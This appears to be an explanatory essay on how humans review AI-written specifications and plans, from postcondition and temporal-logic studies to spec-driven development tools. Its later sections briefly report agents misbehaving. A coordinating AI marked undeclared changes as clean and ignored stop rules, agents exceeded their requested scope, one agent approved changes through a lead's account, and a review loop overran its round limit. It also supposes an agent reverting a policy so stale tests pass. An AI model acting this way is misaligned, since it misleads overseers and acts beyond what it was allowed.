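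In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) gave 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an English description and an LLM-written postcondition. About two-thirds of the participants were professional developers. Participants had to assume that each function was right and decide whether the postcondition described its behaviour accurately. The researchers called a postcondition "correct" if it was sound.

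The participants recognised 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about what they would have caught by guessing. Suppose an LLM writes 200 postconditions and half are incorrect. Reviewers like these would approve 74 correct ones and 51 incorrect ones, so 41% of the approved postconditions would be incorrect, compared with 50% before review.

Asking the reviewers how sure they are wouldn't help much. Participants' average confidence was about 4 out of 5 regardless of whether the postcondition was correct or whether they judged it correctly. Experience with Python, assertions or LLMs didn't predict accuracy either.

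The function with the largest gap returns the common elements of two lists, sorted and without repeats. This was its incorrect postcondition, where `ret` is the result:

`ret == sorted([value for value in l1 if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])`

For the lists [1,1,2] and [1,4], the right result is [1], but the postcondition requires [1,1] because it keeps both copies of 1 from the first list. Only 10% of the people who saw it noticed that it was wrong. The correct version, which 92% accepted, requires the result to be sorted, to have no repeats and to contain only items found in both lists. Like the Dafny contract for the same task, this version is sound but weak, because an empty list meets it. Only about 14 people judged each postcondition, so the figures for single functions are rough.

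In a follow-up, ten developers described their reasoning aloud. They often compared each part of the postcondition with the description. This works well when a condition is missing. One developer noticed, for example, that a postcondition didn't require all the numbers to be integers. It works less well for the common-elements postcondition, where each part looks reasonable and the error appears only when someone tries a list with repeats.

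When the developers thought a postcondition was wrong, they usually worked through an input on which it would fail (18 of 29 cases). But in 14 of those 18 cases, they already suspected an error and used the input to confirm it. Trying such an input before forming an opinion takes longer. This fits the main experiment, where participants spent an average of 123 seconds on incorrect postconditions they caught and 97 seconds on those they wrongly accepted.

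The experiment was originally designed to test whether an English comment beside the postcondition helps. The researchers predicted that it would, but even comments that matched the postcondition exactly did not help significantly. Comments that left out one of its conditions were worse than exact ones. Accuracy with them was 54%, compared with 63% with no comment, though the researchers call this difference anecdotal. Confidence rose from 3.99 to 4.25. An LLM that paraphrases a contract can easily leave out a condition too, and the reader may then feel more confident while understanding less.

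Participants did somewhat better at judging how complete a postcondition was. Among correct postconditions, they tended to give higher ratings to those that catch more bugs, but the rank correlation was weak (0.18, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Participants therefore had some sense of which postconditions were stronger, but one person's rating of a single postcondition is not reliable.

The functions were short, and the postconditions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers also did not expect the large gap between correct and incorrect postconditions and had not set out to test it. However, earlier experiments with a different kind of specification found much the same bias.

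### Reading temporal logic

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested 62 people on signal temporal logic, which suits requirements like the earlier one about a car's speed. Each specification limited the paths that the blue team could take in a game of capture the flag on a grid, and participants had to decide whether every permitted path would win. They could answer that the specification was valid, that no path could satisfy it, or that it allowed blue to lose.

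Participants judged the specifications correctly 45% of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants recognised valid specifications more often than not, but they usually missed those that allowed a loss. The researchers suggest that many participants stopped once they had found a single winning path. For example, if the rules don't cover one of the opponents, a reader who imagines a path that avoids that opponent will approve the rules.

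Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as English with one condition per line, and some as decision trees. They preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. People more familiar with formal methods tended to score slightly higher (a correlation of 0.28). But the 13 who rated themselves familiar were very confident, and equally so whether they were right or wrong.

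The same laboratory then tried to make people think harder. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), 55 people judged similar specifications. Before answering "valid", some had to draw three paths that obeyed the specification and won. Before answering "invalid", they had to draw one that obeyed it and lost. A third group also received automatic feedback on whether each path obeyed the specification.

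| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy are not significant. The overall figure of 65% isn't comparable with the earlier 45%, because there were now two possible answers instead of three. The exercise may have failed because drawing three winning paths doesn't show that no losing path exists. People who wrongly approved an invalid specification were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it. They had understood the rules well enough to follow them, but had not found the path that the rules should have excluded. One participant described a better approach, imagining that the robot wanted to get caught and asking whether the rules would stop it.

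All these results are about people, so a new model doesn't make them outdated. A better model may write fewer wrong specifications, but those that remain could well be harder to spot.

### Asking about one case at a time

Siu and colleagues also reanalysed data from an earlier study in which people judged whether a single run satisfied a formula. Those people were right more often than the participants in the capture-the-flag study. They also had training in temporal logic and only two answers to choose from, which may explain some of the difference, but it makes sense that judging one run is easier than judging every run a formula allows.

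TiCoder, which *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced, asks only about single cases. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe how it works:

1. The user describes a function in English. An LLM writes a number of candidate programs, and also a number of tests, each with an input and a proposed output.
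2. TiCoder runs every test on every program.
3. It selects the test that divides the programs most evenly. A test's score is the size of the smaller group divided by the size of the larger one, where one group passes the test and the other fails it.
4. The user says whether the proposed output is right, wrong or undefined. "Undefined" is for inputs that the function doesn't have to handle, such as the square root of −4.
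5. If the output is right, TiCoder discards the programs that return something else. If it is wrong, TiCoder discards the programs that return it. If it is undefined, all the programs stay.
6. TiCoder asks about further tests until it reaches a limit or runs out of them. The user then receives the approved tests and a ranked list of the remaining programs.

In Lahiri's example, a user asks for a program to "find the shared elements from two lists", and TiCoder proposes two tests. The user says yes to the first, in which [1,2,3] and [2,3,4] should give [2,3]. The user says no to the second, in which [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] should give [2,2], because they want each shared element only once. TiCoder then discards the programs that keep repeats.

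The scoring rule shows which question helps narrow the candidates. Suppose there are four candidates, two that return each shared element once and two that keep repeats. All four pass the first test, so its score is 0/4, or 0, and the answer eliminates none of them. The second test splits them two and two, so its score is 2/2, or 1, and either answer eliminates half of them.

If the user had said yes to [2,2], one more question might have been necessary, because two different programs return [2,2] in the second test. One keeps every item of the first list that also occurs in the second, and the other pairs the items off one by one. Telling them apart requires a new input, such as the lists [2,2] and [2], for which the first program returns [2,2] and the second returns [2].

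The method works only if the candidate programs behave differently. If an LLM asked to "remove duplicates" writes a hundred programs that all keep one copy of each number, no test distinguishes them, and TiCoder has no basis for ranking the question that would expose the misreading above any other. It might help to generate candidates with several models or to ask for programs based on different interpretations of the request, though the study didn't try either.

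### How well the questions work

Fakhoury and colleagues tested this on 15 programmers, six from industry and nine from academia. (Lahiri's article calls all 15 professional developers, but the study's participant list shows otherwise.) Each programmer did three short Python tasks, with a different assistant each time. Each task came with five candidate programs, and the programmer had to find the only correct one. One assistant just showed all five programs. Another first asked whether the proposed outputs of two tests were right, and the third asked the programmer to supply the outputs.

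| Assistant | Correct answers | Average time | Reported mental load (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| Approve or reject an output | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| Supply the output | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% is statistically significant, but the rise to 64% is not, and neither are the differences in time. Both kinds of question significantly reduced participants' reported mental load.

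These results come from favourable conditions. The researchers chose tests that were certain to remove one or two faulty programs, so a participant who answered them correctly had three or four programs left to examine instead of five, which alone makes the right choice easier. Participants were also given a description to work from, so the study measures whether people can apply a stated intent to an example, not whether the questions help them work out what they want.

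Reviewers' answers can depend on whether they are shown a proposed output or asked to supply one. In one test, the task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0, and the input was [1,2,4,6]. The answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed output approved it, but half of those who had to supply the output answered 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that some people might also have approved 3 if the assistant had proposed it. A proposed output makes the question easier when it is right, but a plausible wrong one could mislead people. In another task, however, both proposed outputs were wrong, and every participant rejected them.

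A single wrong answer makes TiCoder discard every correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues consider it essential that users can skip a question.

They also simulated many more users by letting a reference program answer the questions. On a benchmark of 427 small Python problems, GPT-4's first suggestion was right 67% of the time without questions, 82% after one approve-or-reject question and 84% after five, so nearly all of the benefit came from the first question. The reference program never makes a mistake, which makes these figures an upper limit for real users. (The abstract gives an average gain of 46 percentage points after five questions, but the results table, averaged over all models and both benchmarks, gives about 33 even for the version in which the user supplies outputs.)

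The same idea could spare people from reading temporal logic. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), the user labels example runs of a system, such as a delivery robot, and each label removes every candidate formula that disagrees with it. The learner can start from millions of formulas. Like TiCoder, this approach needs a user who already knows which behaviour is acceptable.

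### When the criteria change

People often find out what they want by looking at results. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) describes a study in which nine practitioners used a tool called EvalGen to define checks for an LLM that picked out well-known people and organisations from tweets. EvalGen suggests criteria, writes a check for each one and keeps the checks that agree best with the user's grades of sample outputs.

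Five of the nine participants changed their criteria while grading. They added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants first required everything the LLM extracted to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require this of only most of it. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift" and describe a circular problem in which people need criteria to grade outputs but need to grade outputs to work out their criteria.

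Two participants chose to grade some outputs before they settled on any criteria, and both found it useful. One said some of the rules that emerged were not in the prompt. A third participant, who had started with the criteria, said afterwards that the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

Grading also showed that participants could mean different things by the same rule. All of them wanted no hashtags in the output. One thought the LLM shouldn't extract Nike from "#Nike" at all, while another was happy with "Nike" as long as the # symbol was gone. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looks for the symbol, so it suited only the second participant.

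The study is small, and most participants worked on a task the researchers had chosen, so their criteria may have been less settled than for their own product. Still, the study is a good reason not to treat the first approved specification as final. A team can show the user varied outputs before writing the specification, and go back to earlier answers when a criterion changes. One participant twice gave a bad grade just to be consistent with earlier grades. Keeping the discarded programs would also help in a system like TiCoder, since a user who changes an answer may need one of them back.

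Reviewers can change their criteria without bringing the specification closer to the intent. "Most of it must be proper nouns" may be what the two participants wanted all along, or they may have lowered their standard because the LLM kept missing it. Asking reviewers why they changed a criterion can help distinguish these cases. If the rule comes from a law or a contract, the reviewer may have no authority to relax it, however many outputs break it.

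### Reviewing rules extracted from a document

A written policy gives the reviewer something fixed to compare the specification with. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which tests a chatbot's answers against logical rules. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the service extracts the rules and their variables from a customer's document, such as a policy on employee benefits, and the customer then reviews and tests them.

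The service produces a "fidelity report" for the review. It separately scores how much of the document the rules cover and how accurate they are, and it links every rule and variable to statements in the document. Each rule also has its own accuracy score with a written justification, according to AWS's *AutomatedReasoningPolicyRuleReport*. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026) presents the links as a way to review rules using content that users already know.

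After reading the rules, the customer uses generated scenarios to check whether they are right, and question-and-answer tests to check whether the service translates ordinary language into logic correctly. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) announced that the service can generate the question-and-answer tests from the uploaded document. Customers can also suggest changes to the rules in plain language.

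The links suit the way the developers in Kaufman and colleagues' study worked, since a reviewer can compare one rule with one sentence. But some errors appear only when rules combine. Suppose a document says that employees qualify for parental leave after one year, and further down that part-time employees qualify after two. The extracted rules might be:

- If an employee has worked for at least one year, the employee qualifies.
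- If a part-time employee has worked for at least two years, the employee qualifies.

Each rule matches its sentence, but the first also covers part-time employees, so the second has no effect. A scenario in which a part-time employee qualifies after 18 months would make the mistake obvious to anyone in the personnel department.

AWS's pages describe what its reviewers see, but that isn't evidence that they catch the errors. People already tend to approve what they read, and a high accuracy score next to a rule may encourage them, so it might be better to show the score after the reviewer has decided. Questions that the service generates from the document can contain the same misreading as the rules, just as generated tests can contain the same misreading as a contract.

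AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (June 2026) announced two automated ways to improve a policy, one of them for customers who have written their own tests in natural language. A team that uses its tests to improve the policy should leave a few out and use those to check the result.

### What to show a reviewer

A reviewer can look at the formula, a paraphrase of it, an example or a counterexample. An example is an input with a proposed output. A counterexample is a case where the specification appears wrong because it accepts a strange output or rejects a reasonable one. The table uses the common-elements task again.

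| What the reviewer sees | In the common-elements task | Errors it can reveal | Errors it tends to hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | `all(i in l1 and i in l2 for i in ret)` | A missing condition that the request states outright | Conditions that look right but fail on some inputs |
| Paraphrase | "Every item in the result is in both lists" | Missing or added conditions, if the paraphrase is accurate | Anything the paraphrase omits |
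| Example | Should [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] give [2,2]? | A reading of the request that the user didn't intend | Errors on other inputs, and misreadings that all the candidates share |
| Counterexample that the specification accepts | For [1,2] and [2,3], it accepts an empty list | A specification that is too weak | Errors that the search for cases doesn't reach |
| Counterexample that the specification rejects | For [1,1,2] and [1,4], it rejects [1] | A specification that is too strong | Errors that the search for cases doesn't reach |

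None of these studies compared all of these formats with the same people and the same errors, but together they suggest that software should find the cases that reveal errors and a person should judge them. In the first temporal-logic study, people usually missed specifications that allowed a loss, and in the second, having people draw paths didn't significantly improve their accuracy. In the TiCoder study, people mostly judged a case correctly once the assistant had chosen it. Hurley and colleagues similarly propose generating edge cases automatically, by looking for behaviour that only just satisfies the specification. Reviewers could also judge altered outputs that a contract fails to reject, which testers already collect when they measure completeness.

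The wording of a question can also reduce reviewers' tendency to approve. Siu and colleagues recommend showing people several specifications and asking which one is valid, instead of asking whether a particular one is. The same should work for examples. Reviewers can't simply agree when asked, "For [1,2,2] and [2,2,3], do you want [2], [2,2] or something else?" They should also be able to answer that the case can't happen, that either output is fine, or that they don't know.

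Examples can't replace the formula when the specification has to hold for every input. Someone who knows the notation still has to read the formula, preferably after the examples have settled what the request means, and should try a few awkward inputs before deciding. A team can measure its reviewers' reliability by mixing in specifications with known errors. If the reviewers miss half of them, as the programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' study did, the team shouldn't count their approval as an independent check on the other specifications.

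## Where human decisions belong when AI writes the requirements and plans

Coding agents now draft software requirements, a technical plan and a task list before they write the code, and a person approves some or all of these documents along the way. Developers call this spec-driven development. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found spec-driven development files in more than 73,000 public GitHub repositories, nearly all of them added since the start of 2025.

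Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, distinguishes three levels of the practice:

- Spec-first: the team writes a specification for the task at hand and may then discard it.
- Spec-anchored: the team keeps the specification and edits it whenever the feature changes.
- Spec-as-source: people edit only the specification and never touch the code.

The level determines how long an approved specification has to stay correct. A specification that the team discards only has to be correct for one task, but if the specification is the source, an error the reviewer missed can return every time an agent regenerates the code.

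### Which documents the AI writes, and where a person approves them

Spec Kit is GitHub's open-source toolkit for spec-driven development. According to GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025), the user writes a short prompt about what they want and why, and the agent generates the full specification. The user then gives some technical direction, which the agent turns into an implementation plan. Two more commands have the agent produce the task list and then carry out the tasks.

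GitHub's *Spec Kit* also lists two optional commands. One clarifies vague parts of the specification before planning starts, and the other looks for gaps and inconsistencies between the documents before coding starts. A user would most naturally choose between two readings of the request during the clarifying step, which is easy to skip.

Kiro, a coding tool from Amazon, writes three files, usually in this order: `requirements.md`, `design.md` and `tasks.md`. The user can also start from the design. According to Böckeler, the requirements are user stories ("As a customer, I want…") with acceptance criteria in the form "given…, when…, then…". Kiro's *From chat to specs* describes the breaks between phases as natural points for people to review and modify the documents.

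Agarwal and colleagues compared what the tools prescribe and also measured published specifications. The table includes OpenSpec, the tool used for most of the files in their sample.

| | Spec Kit | Kiro | OpenSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where a person approves | The user starts each step | Between phases | No approval required |
| After the code is written | The team decides whether to update the specification | The tool keeps one current specification per feature | The tool keeps a current specification and an archive of changes |
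| Median length | 1,286 words | 877 words | 334 words for an open change |

Kiro's Quick Spec mode generates requirements without a manual review step, according to *Kiro Spec-Driven Development*, a guide by another vendor, Verdent. The guide recommends running Kiro's automatic analysis of the requirements afterwards. Such an analysis can find contradictions between requirements, but it can't replace checking them against what the user wants.

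### What users and researchers report

Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, tried three of these tools in September 2025. According to another writer's summary of her *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, Kiro turned one small bug into four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. She concluded that writing a structured specification first is valuable, but that the tools create too much to review, give a false sense of control and don't adapt well to problems of different sizes. Scott Logic's *Putting Spec Kit Through Its Paces* (2025) similarly criticizes "a sea of markdown documents" and long waits for the agent.

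These are individual trials of early versions. But in a 2026 Thoughtworks podcast, Böckeler still found the word "spec" fuzzy, since it can mean anything from an elaborate prompt to 50 files. She also recalled a time when a request was too vague and the AI decided whether the software should have a database.

In the main field study of 2026, Agarwal and colleagues analysed discussions on Reddit, examined 266 active repositories, and interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built such tools. Nearly all the interviewees had agents draft their specifications. Seven read the specifications in full, seven skimmed them or read parts, and five left the review mainly to other agents. Those who read everything typically worked in organisations where several people reviewed specifications together.

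In the repositories, 98.3% of the specification files had a single author. Bots wrote 68.5% of the comments attached to specifications, and people started comment threads in only 31 of the 266 repositories. Teams may well discuss specifications elsewhere, so this is weak evidence about how carefully anyone reads them.

Most interviewees found that agents worked more reliably with a specification, but they couldn't separate this effect from improvements in the models. One team on Reddit compared working from a specification with direct prompting. Working from a specification used two to three times as many tokens and took about twice as long, and the team couldn't prove that the code was better.

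Experiments are scarce. In *Spec Kit Agents*, Taghavi and Bhavani (2026) added steps that look up evidence in the repository before each phase and check the documents against it. Over 128 runs, this raised a quality score by 0.15 on a scale from 1 to 5. The gain is small, and an LLM judge assigned the score, not a person who had wanted the software. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) describes a four-month Spec Kit pilot with 14 experienced engineers, but presents it as an illustration, not a controlled experiment.

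Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, studied nine features in their own projects. In their workflow, an AI reviewer checks every document against a fixed list of defects, and then the user must approve it. Although the reviewer was instructed to expect no defects most of the time, it reported a blocking fault in 15 of 20 first reviews. This is a reason to be suspicious of first drafts, but it doesn't measure how many were really faulty, because an AI model made the judgements and the study had no comparison group.

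None of these studies compares the same work with and without human approval, so nobody knows how many errors the approval step catches.

### Why approving a long document is a weak safeguard

A simple calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose a requirements document has 40 clauses, and each has an independent 5% chance of being wrong. These figures are assumptions, not measurements. The chance that all 40 are right is

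0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13

Now suppose a reviewer catches and corrects half of the errors and never spoils a correct clause. Each clause then has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, and the chance that all are right is

0.975⁴⁰ ≈ 0.36

So the approved document still contains at least one error almost two times out of three. The assumption that half the errors are caught may be optimistic, because the programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment recognised about half of the incorrect postconditions when looking at just one short function at a time.

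| Review | Chance that all 40 clauses are right |
|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| Catches half of the errors in 10 clauses and skips the other 30 | 17% |
| Catches half of the errors in all 40 | 36% |
| Catches 95% of the errors in all 40 | 90% |

Real errors aren't independent, because an agent that misunderstands the request as a whole will get many clauses wrong together. In the extreme case, one misunderstanding makes either every clause wrong or none. The document is then entirely right 95% of the time, and asking a single question about that misunderstanding is more useful than reading all 40 clauses. In another respect, the calculation is too optimistic because it ignores missing clauses, and the most important clause may be missing even if all 40 are correct.

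The reviewer can do much better by concentrating on fewer clauses. Suppose ten of the 40 would cause serious harm if they were wrong. If the reviewer skims those ten and catches half of the errors, there is a 78% chance that all ten are right. If the reviewer instead works through an example for each and catches 90% of the errors, the chance is 95%. The other 30 clauses are no more likely to be right than before, but errors in them take less work to fix later.

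Acceptance criteria are a good place for human decisions to start because they define what counts as a correct result. Agarwal and colleagues' interviews give this some support. Of the 11 interviewees who relied on acceptance criteria or tests that people had defined or checked, two described verification as hard or unsolved, compared with six of the other ten. This is only an association in what interviewees reported, and it doesn't show that their software had fewer defects.

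Reviewers have to read a lot of implementation detail. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that 77.6% of the specifications contain it, and three-quarters of those name particular classes, functions, files, data structures or library versions. These names can change while what the software should do stays the same. The researchers recommend that tools start with what the software must do and mark the rest as temporary.

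### When the intent changes after approval

An approved requirement can also become wrong when someone later changes their mind. *Spec-Driven Development* (Eisele, 2026) describes an example with IBM's coding assistant Bob in which a shopping-cart policy changed from 30 days to 90. The design had the new number, but the code still had the old one. All the old tests passed, and every requirement was still linked to its tests by an ID, but the conditions those tests checked didn't reflect the new decision.

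Suppose, for illustration, that the policy is about how long a shop keeps an abandoned cart, and that there are two tests:

- On day 29, the cart is still there.
- On day 31, the cart is gone.

Code with the old 30-day rule passes both tests. Under the new rule, the cart should still be there on day 31, so the second test now checks for the wrong behaviour. Code that correctly keeps the cart for 90 days would fail it, and an agent told to keep all tests passing could make it pass by going back to 30 days. A test for day 60 would reveal the problem, because the cart should be there under the new rule and gone under the old one.

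The links are still useful if a tool treats them as a list of things to recheck. When a requirement changes, the tool can mark every linked test as unconfirmed until someone compares its expected result with the new version. An intact link shows only that the test was once meant for that requirement.

Comparing the specification with the code would also reveal the mismatch, but not how to repair it. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a specification that ends a session after 30 minutes while the code ends it after 60. The agent may have ignored the specification, in which case the code is wrong, or the team may have later decided on 60 and forgotten to update the specification. The only way to tell which one to change is to check a record of the decision or ask the person who made it. Urgent repairs make this worse, since several interviewees skipped the specification for bug fixes,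 and one said there is no time for it when a running system fails.

Lahiri lists changes to existing software as an open problem for intent formalization. A user who asks to "make it 90 days" also wants certain behaviour to stay as it is, but doesn't say which, and the existing code and tests only partly record it. Some old tests check for behaviour the user still wants, while others check for the rule the user has just replaced.

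People also change the work while an agent is doing it. In Abdo and Brom's workflow, each task lists the files the agent may change, and after each block of tasks the AI that coordinates the work checks whether anything else has changed. It recorded undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks, mostly because of requests the two researchers made during the run and changes by the software environment. The rules require it to stop whenever it finds an undeclared change, but it stopped in only four cases. The researchers also found other undeclared changes that the coordinating AI had recorded as clean.

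Those extra requests may have been sensible, but the approved plan no longer described what the user wanted, and the workflow had no rule for amending it. A team needs a quick way to approve amendments, or people will make changes informally and the documents will become outdated.

### Plans that agents write for themselves

An agent that turns a request into a list of steps makes many small decisions, and ideally it would ask about the ones that matter. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues found in *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025) that models struggled to distinguish coding tasks with missing information from complete ones. When the models interacted with a simulated user, they obtained useful information and did significantly better. Newer models may be better at noticing what is missing.

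In a related experiment reported by Abdo and Brom, Qu and colleagues tested whether agents stay within the request by running Claude Code with the model GLM-4.6 on 76 pairs of harmless tasks. The agent never went beyond the request when the prompt ended with a statement of what was authorised and what was out of scope, but did so in 17.1% of runs without that statement. This shows that the agent couldn't be trusted to work out the boundary alone, though the experiment didn't count questions. Writing down what is out of scope takes a minute and seems well worth doing.

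Tools can also ask users questions as part of the process. Abdo and Brom's workflow begins by interviewing the user, one question per message, and then records the decision, the alternatives the user rejected, and an observable sign that would be a reason to reconsider the decision. Several of Agarwal and colleagues' interviewees valued this kind of conversation, and some discovered what they hadn't decided when they read the agent's draft. However, no interviewee described a tool that presents alternative designs or records the rejected ones.

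An agent asks only about points it flags as uncertain, so its questions, like TiCoder's, can fail to reveal a misreading it hasn't flagged. Instructing the agent to list even its seemingly obvious assumptions may help.

In practice, people differ a lot in how they approve plans. Seven interviewees approved each phase of each change, sometimes after only skimming the document. Ten approved the specification and then let agents implement it with little supervision, relying on tests and review agents. For these ten, approving the specification was the last human decision before the software was built.

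Sometimes the approval doesn't come from a person. Abdo and Brom cite a twelve-week study of a financial technology startup that required someone other than the author to review each change. In 71 of 263 cases (27%), the only approval came from an agent using the technical lead's account. They also cite a classification of six ways the software around a model can execute something other than what the person approved. An approval therefore needs to identify the person and the exact version approved, and a later edit should cancel it.

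Enforcing these rules in ordinary software is safer than putting them in a prompt. In another study that Abdo and Brom describe, an AI author and an AI reviewer worked in a loop. When the limit on rounds was only in the prompt, one loop ran for 67 rounds despite a limit of 30.

The same questions arise when agents do research. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had a system able to do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that "people still set our research priorities". This is the company's own account of its practice, and it doesn't specify who makes the decisions below that level. If people decide that a model should become more reliable and an agent chooses how to measure reliability, the agent's choice determines much of what the work will achieve, as the fitness function did in Eureka.

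### How much to settle in advance

Lahiri objects that Spec Kit's documents improve traceability but remain informal, so no tool can check the code against them mechanically. He would have teams turn at least the ambiguous parts into tests or contracts. In the cart example, a test for day 60 would have failed when run against the old code. But a person still has to confirm the expected result of any test.

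The most ambitious proposal for formal specifications goes far beyond software that runs inside a computer. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that an AI system should come with a guarantee built from three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
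- A verifier produces a certificate, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

In Jackson's terms, the world model supplies the assumptions about the environment (E) and the safety specification is the requirement (R). This has an advantage over checking code against a contract, because the requirement is about effects in the world, where people's interests lie. But someone has to write R. For a delivery robot, "never hit anything at more than walking pace" is a manageable requirement, but "cause no unacceptable harm" would require someone to decide how much risk to a pedestrian is acceptable, who may accept it on whose behalf, and whether a late delivery of medicine counts as harm.

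Critics have concentrated on the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that proofs about AI systems in the physical world can at best cover rough approximations of how they will behave, and that the most serious threats are too complex to model. Supporters can answer that the guarantee is explicitly relative to the model, that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that narrow applications are a sensible place to start. This is a good answer for a warehouse robot but less convincing for a general-purpose assistant, where both the possible effects and the standards for judging them are open-ended. Even a narrow, carefully engineered system can depend on a false assumption, like the one about wheels in the Warsaw landing.

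Many practitioners object to settling anything in advance. A post by the software company Marmelab, summarised in daily.dev's *Spec-Driven Development*, compares Kiro and Spec Kit to the waterfall method, in which a team completes the requirements before it starts to build. It recommends giving the agent small, simple instructions instead, so that each step brings the product closer to what the user wants. Some evidence supports this argument. Agarwal and colleagues' interviewees kept refining their intent as they built, and some made a prototype first when they had only a vague idea. People in Shankar and colleagues' study also changed their criteria after seeing results.

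But working software only corrects the mistakes that somebody sees. A user notices at once that a button is in the wrong place. The same user won't notice on the day of the demonstration that carts disappear after 30 days. Some faults need an unlikely coincidence as well. Eisele describes an inventory program in which a model checker, a tool that explores possible sequences of events, found one that let two callers reserve the last item. Someone trying the program alone would probably never see this happen. (The check covered a formal model of the program. Neither it nor a separate proof of the arithmetic established that the Java code matched the formal version, so that still needed tests and review.)

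It therefore makes sense to use a prototype to settle whatever is easy to see and change, such as layout or wording. Rules whose effects are rare, delayed or impossible to undo should be written down first, with an example that a tool can run. One such rule is when a shop deletes customers' carts, since it can't restore them afterward.

### Decisions for people and checks for tools

A tool can do a check by itself if the answer follows from what people have already written down or measured. For example, it can check whether two clauses contradict each other, whether every requirement has a test, and whether an agent changed an undeclared file. If two careful people could read every document and still want different results, the question needs a decision. If people leave that question to an agent, the agent makes the decision, often without telling anyone.

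The cart policy involves five kinds of decision, each with some work that tools can do.

| Decision for a person | In the cart example | Work for tools |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between readings | Do the 90 days start when the shopper creates the cart or last changes it? | Find cases in which the readings give different results |
| Trade-offs | Is a longer-lived cart worth keeping personal data for longer? | Estimate the sales, storage and risk under each option |
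| Scope | Does the new rule apply to carts that already exist? | List the affected features, and block changes outside the agreed ones |
| Exceptions | What happens to an item that the shop no longer sells? | Search for cases in which two rules conflict or no rule applies |
| Accepting changes | Is 90 the new policy or a typing error in the design? | Find every test, document and piece of code that still uses 30 |

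Each decision also has to go to the right person. A developer can decide how to store the carts, but whoever is responsible for privacy should decide how long the shop may keep the data, though the law may already specify this. Whether shoppers really come back after 60 days is a question of fact, so the team should check sales records rather than defer to the most senior person in the meeting.

Nobody has time to make every choice, so people can deliberately leave some to the agent. They can say, for example, that any order of items in the cart is fine, or that the agent may choose a default if it would be easy to change later. The agent should report the default it chose. This differs from an agent silently filling a gap, because someone has considered what could go wrong and decided that it doesn't matter much.

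Along with the full specification, the agent could submit for approval a separate page listing only the choices it had to make, with the alternatives for each and one case in which they give different results. For the cart, an entry might read: "A shopper adds a book on 1 January and a pen on 1 March. On 15 April, is the cart still there?" The cart is gone if the 90 days start with the first item, but still there if they start with the latest change. The shop's manager can answer that without reading the requirements. The answer can then go into the tests, with the manager's name and the date beside it so that anyone who later wants to change the rule knows whom to ask.
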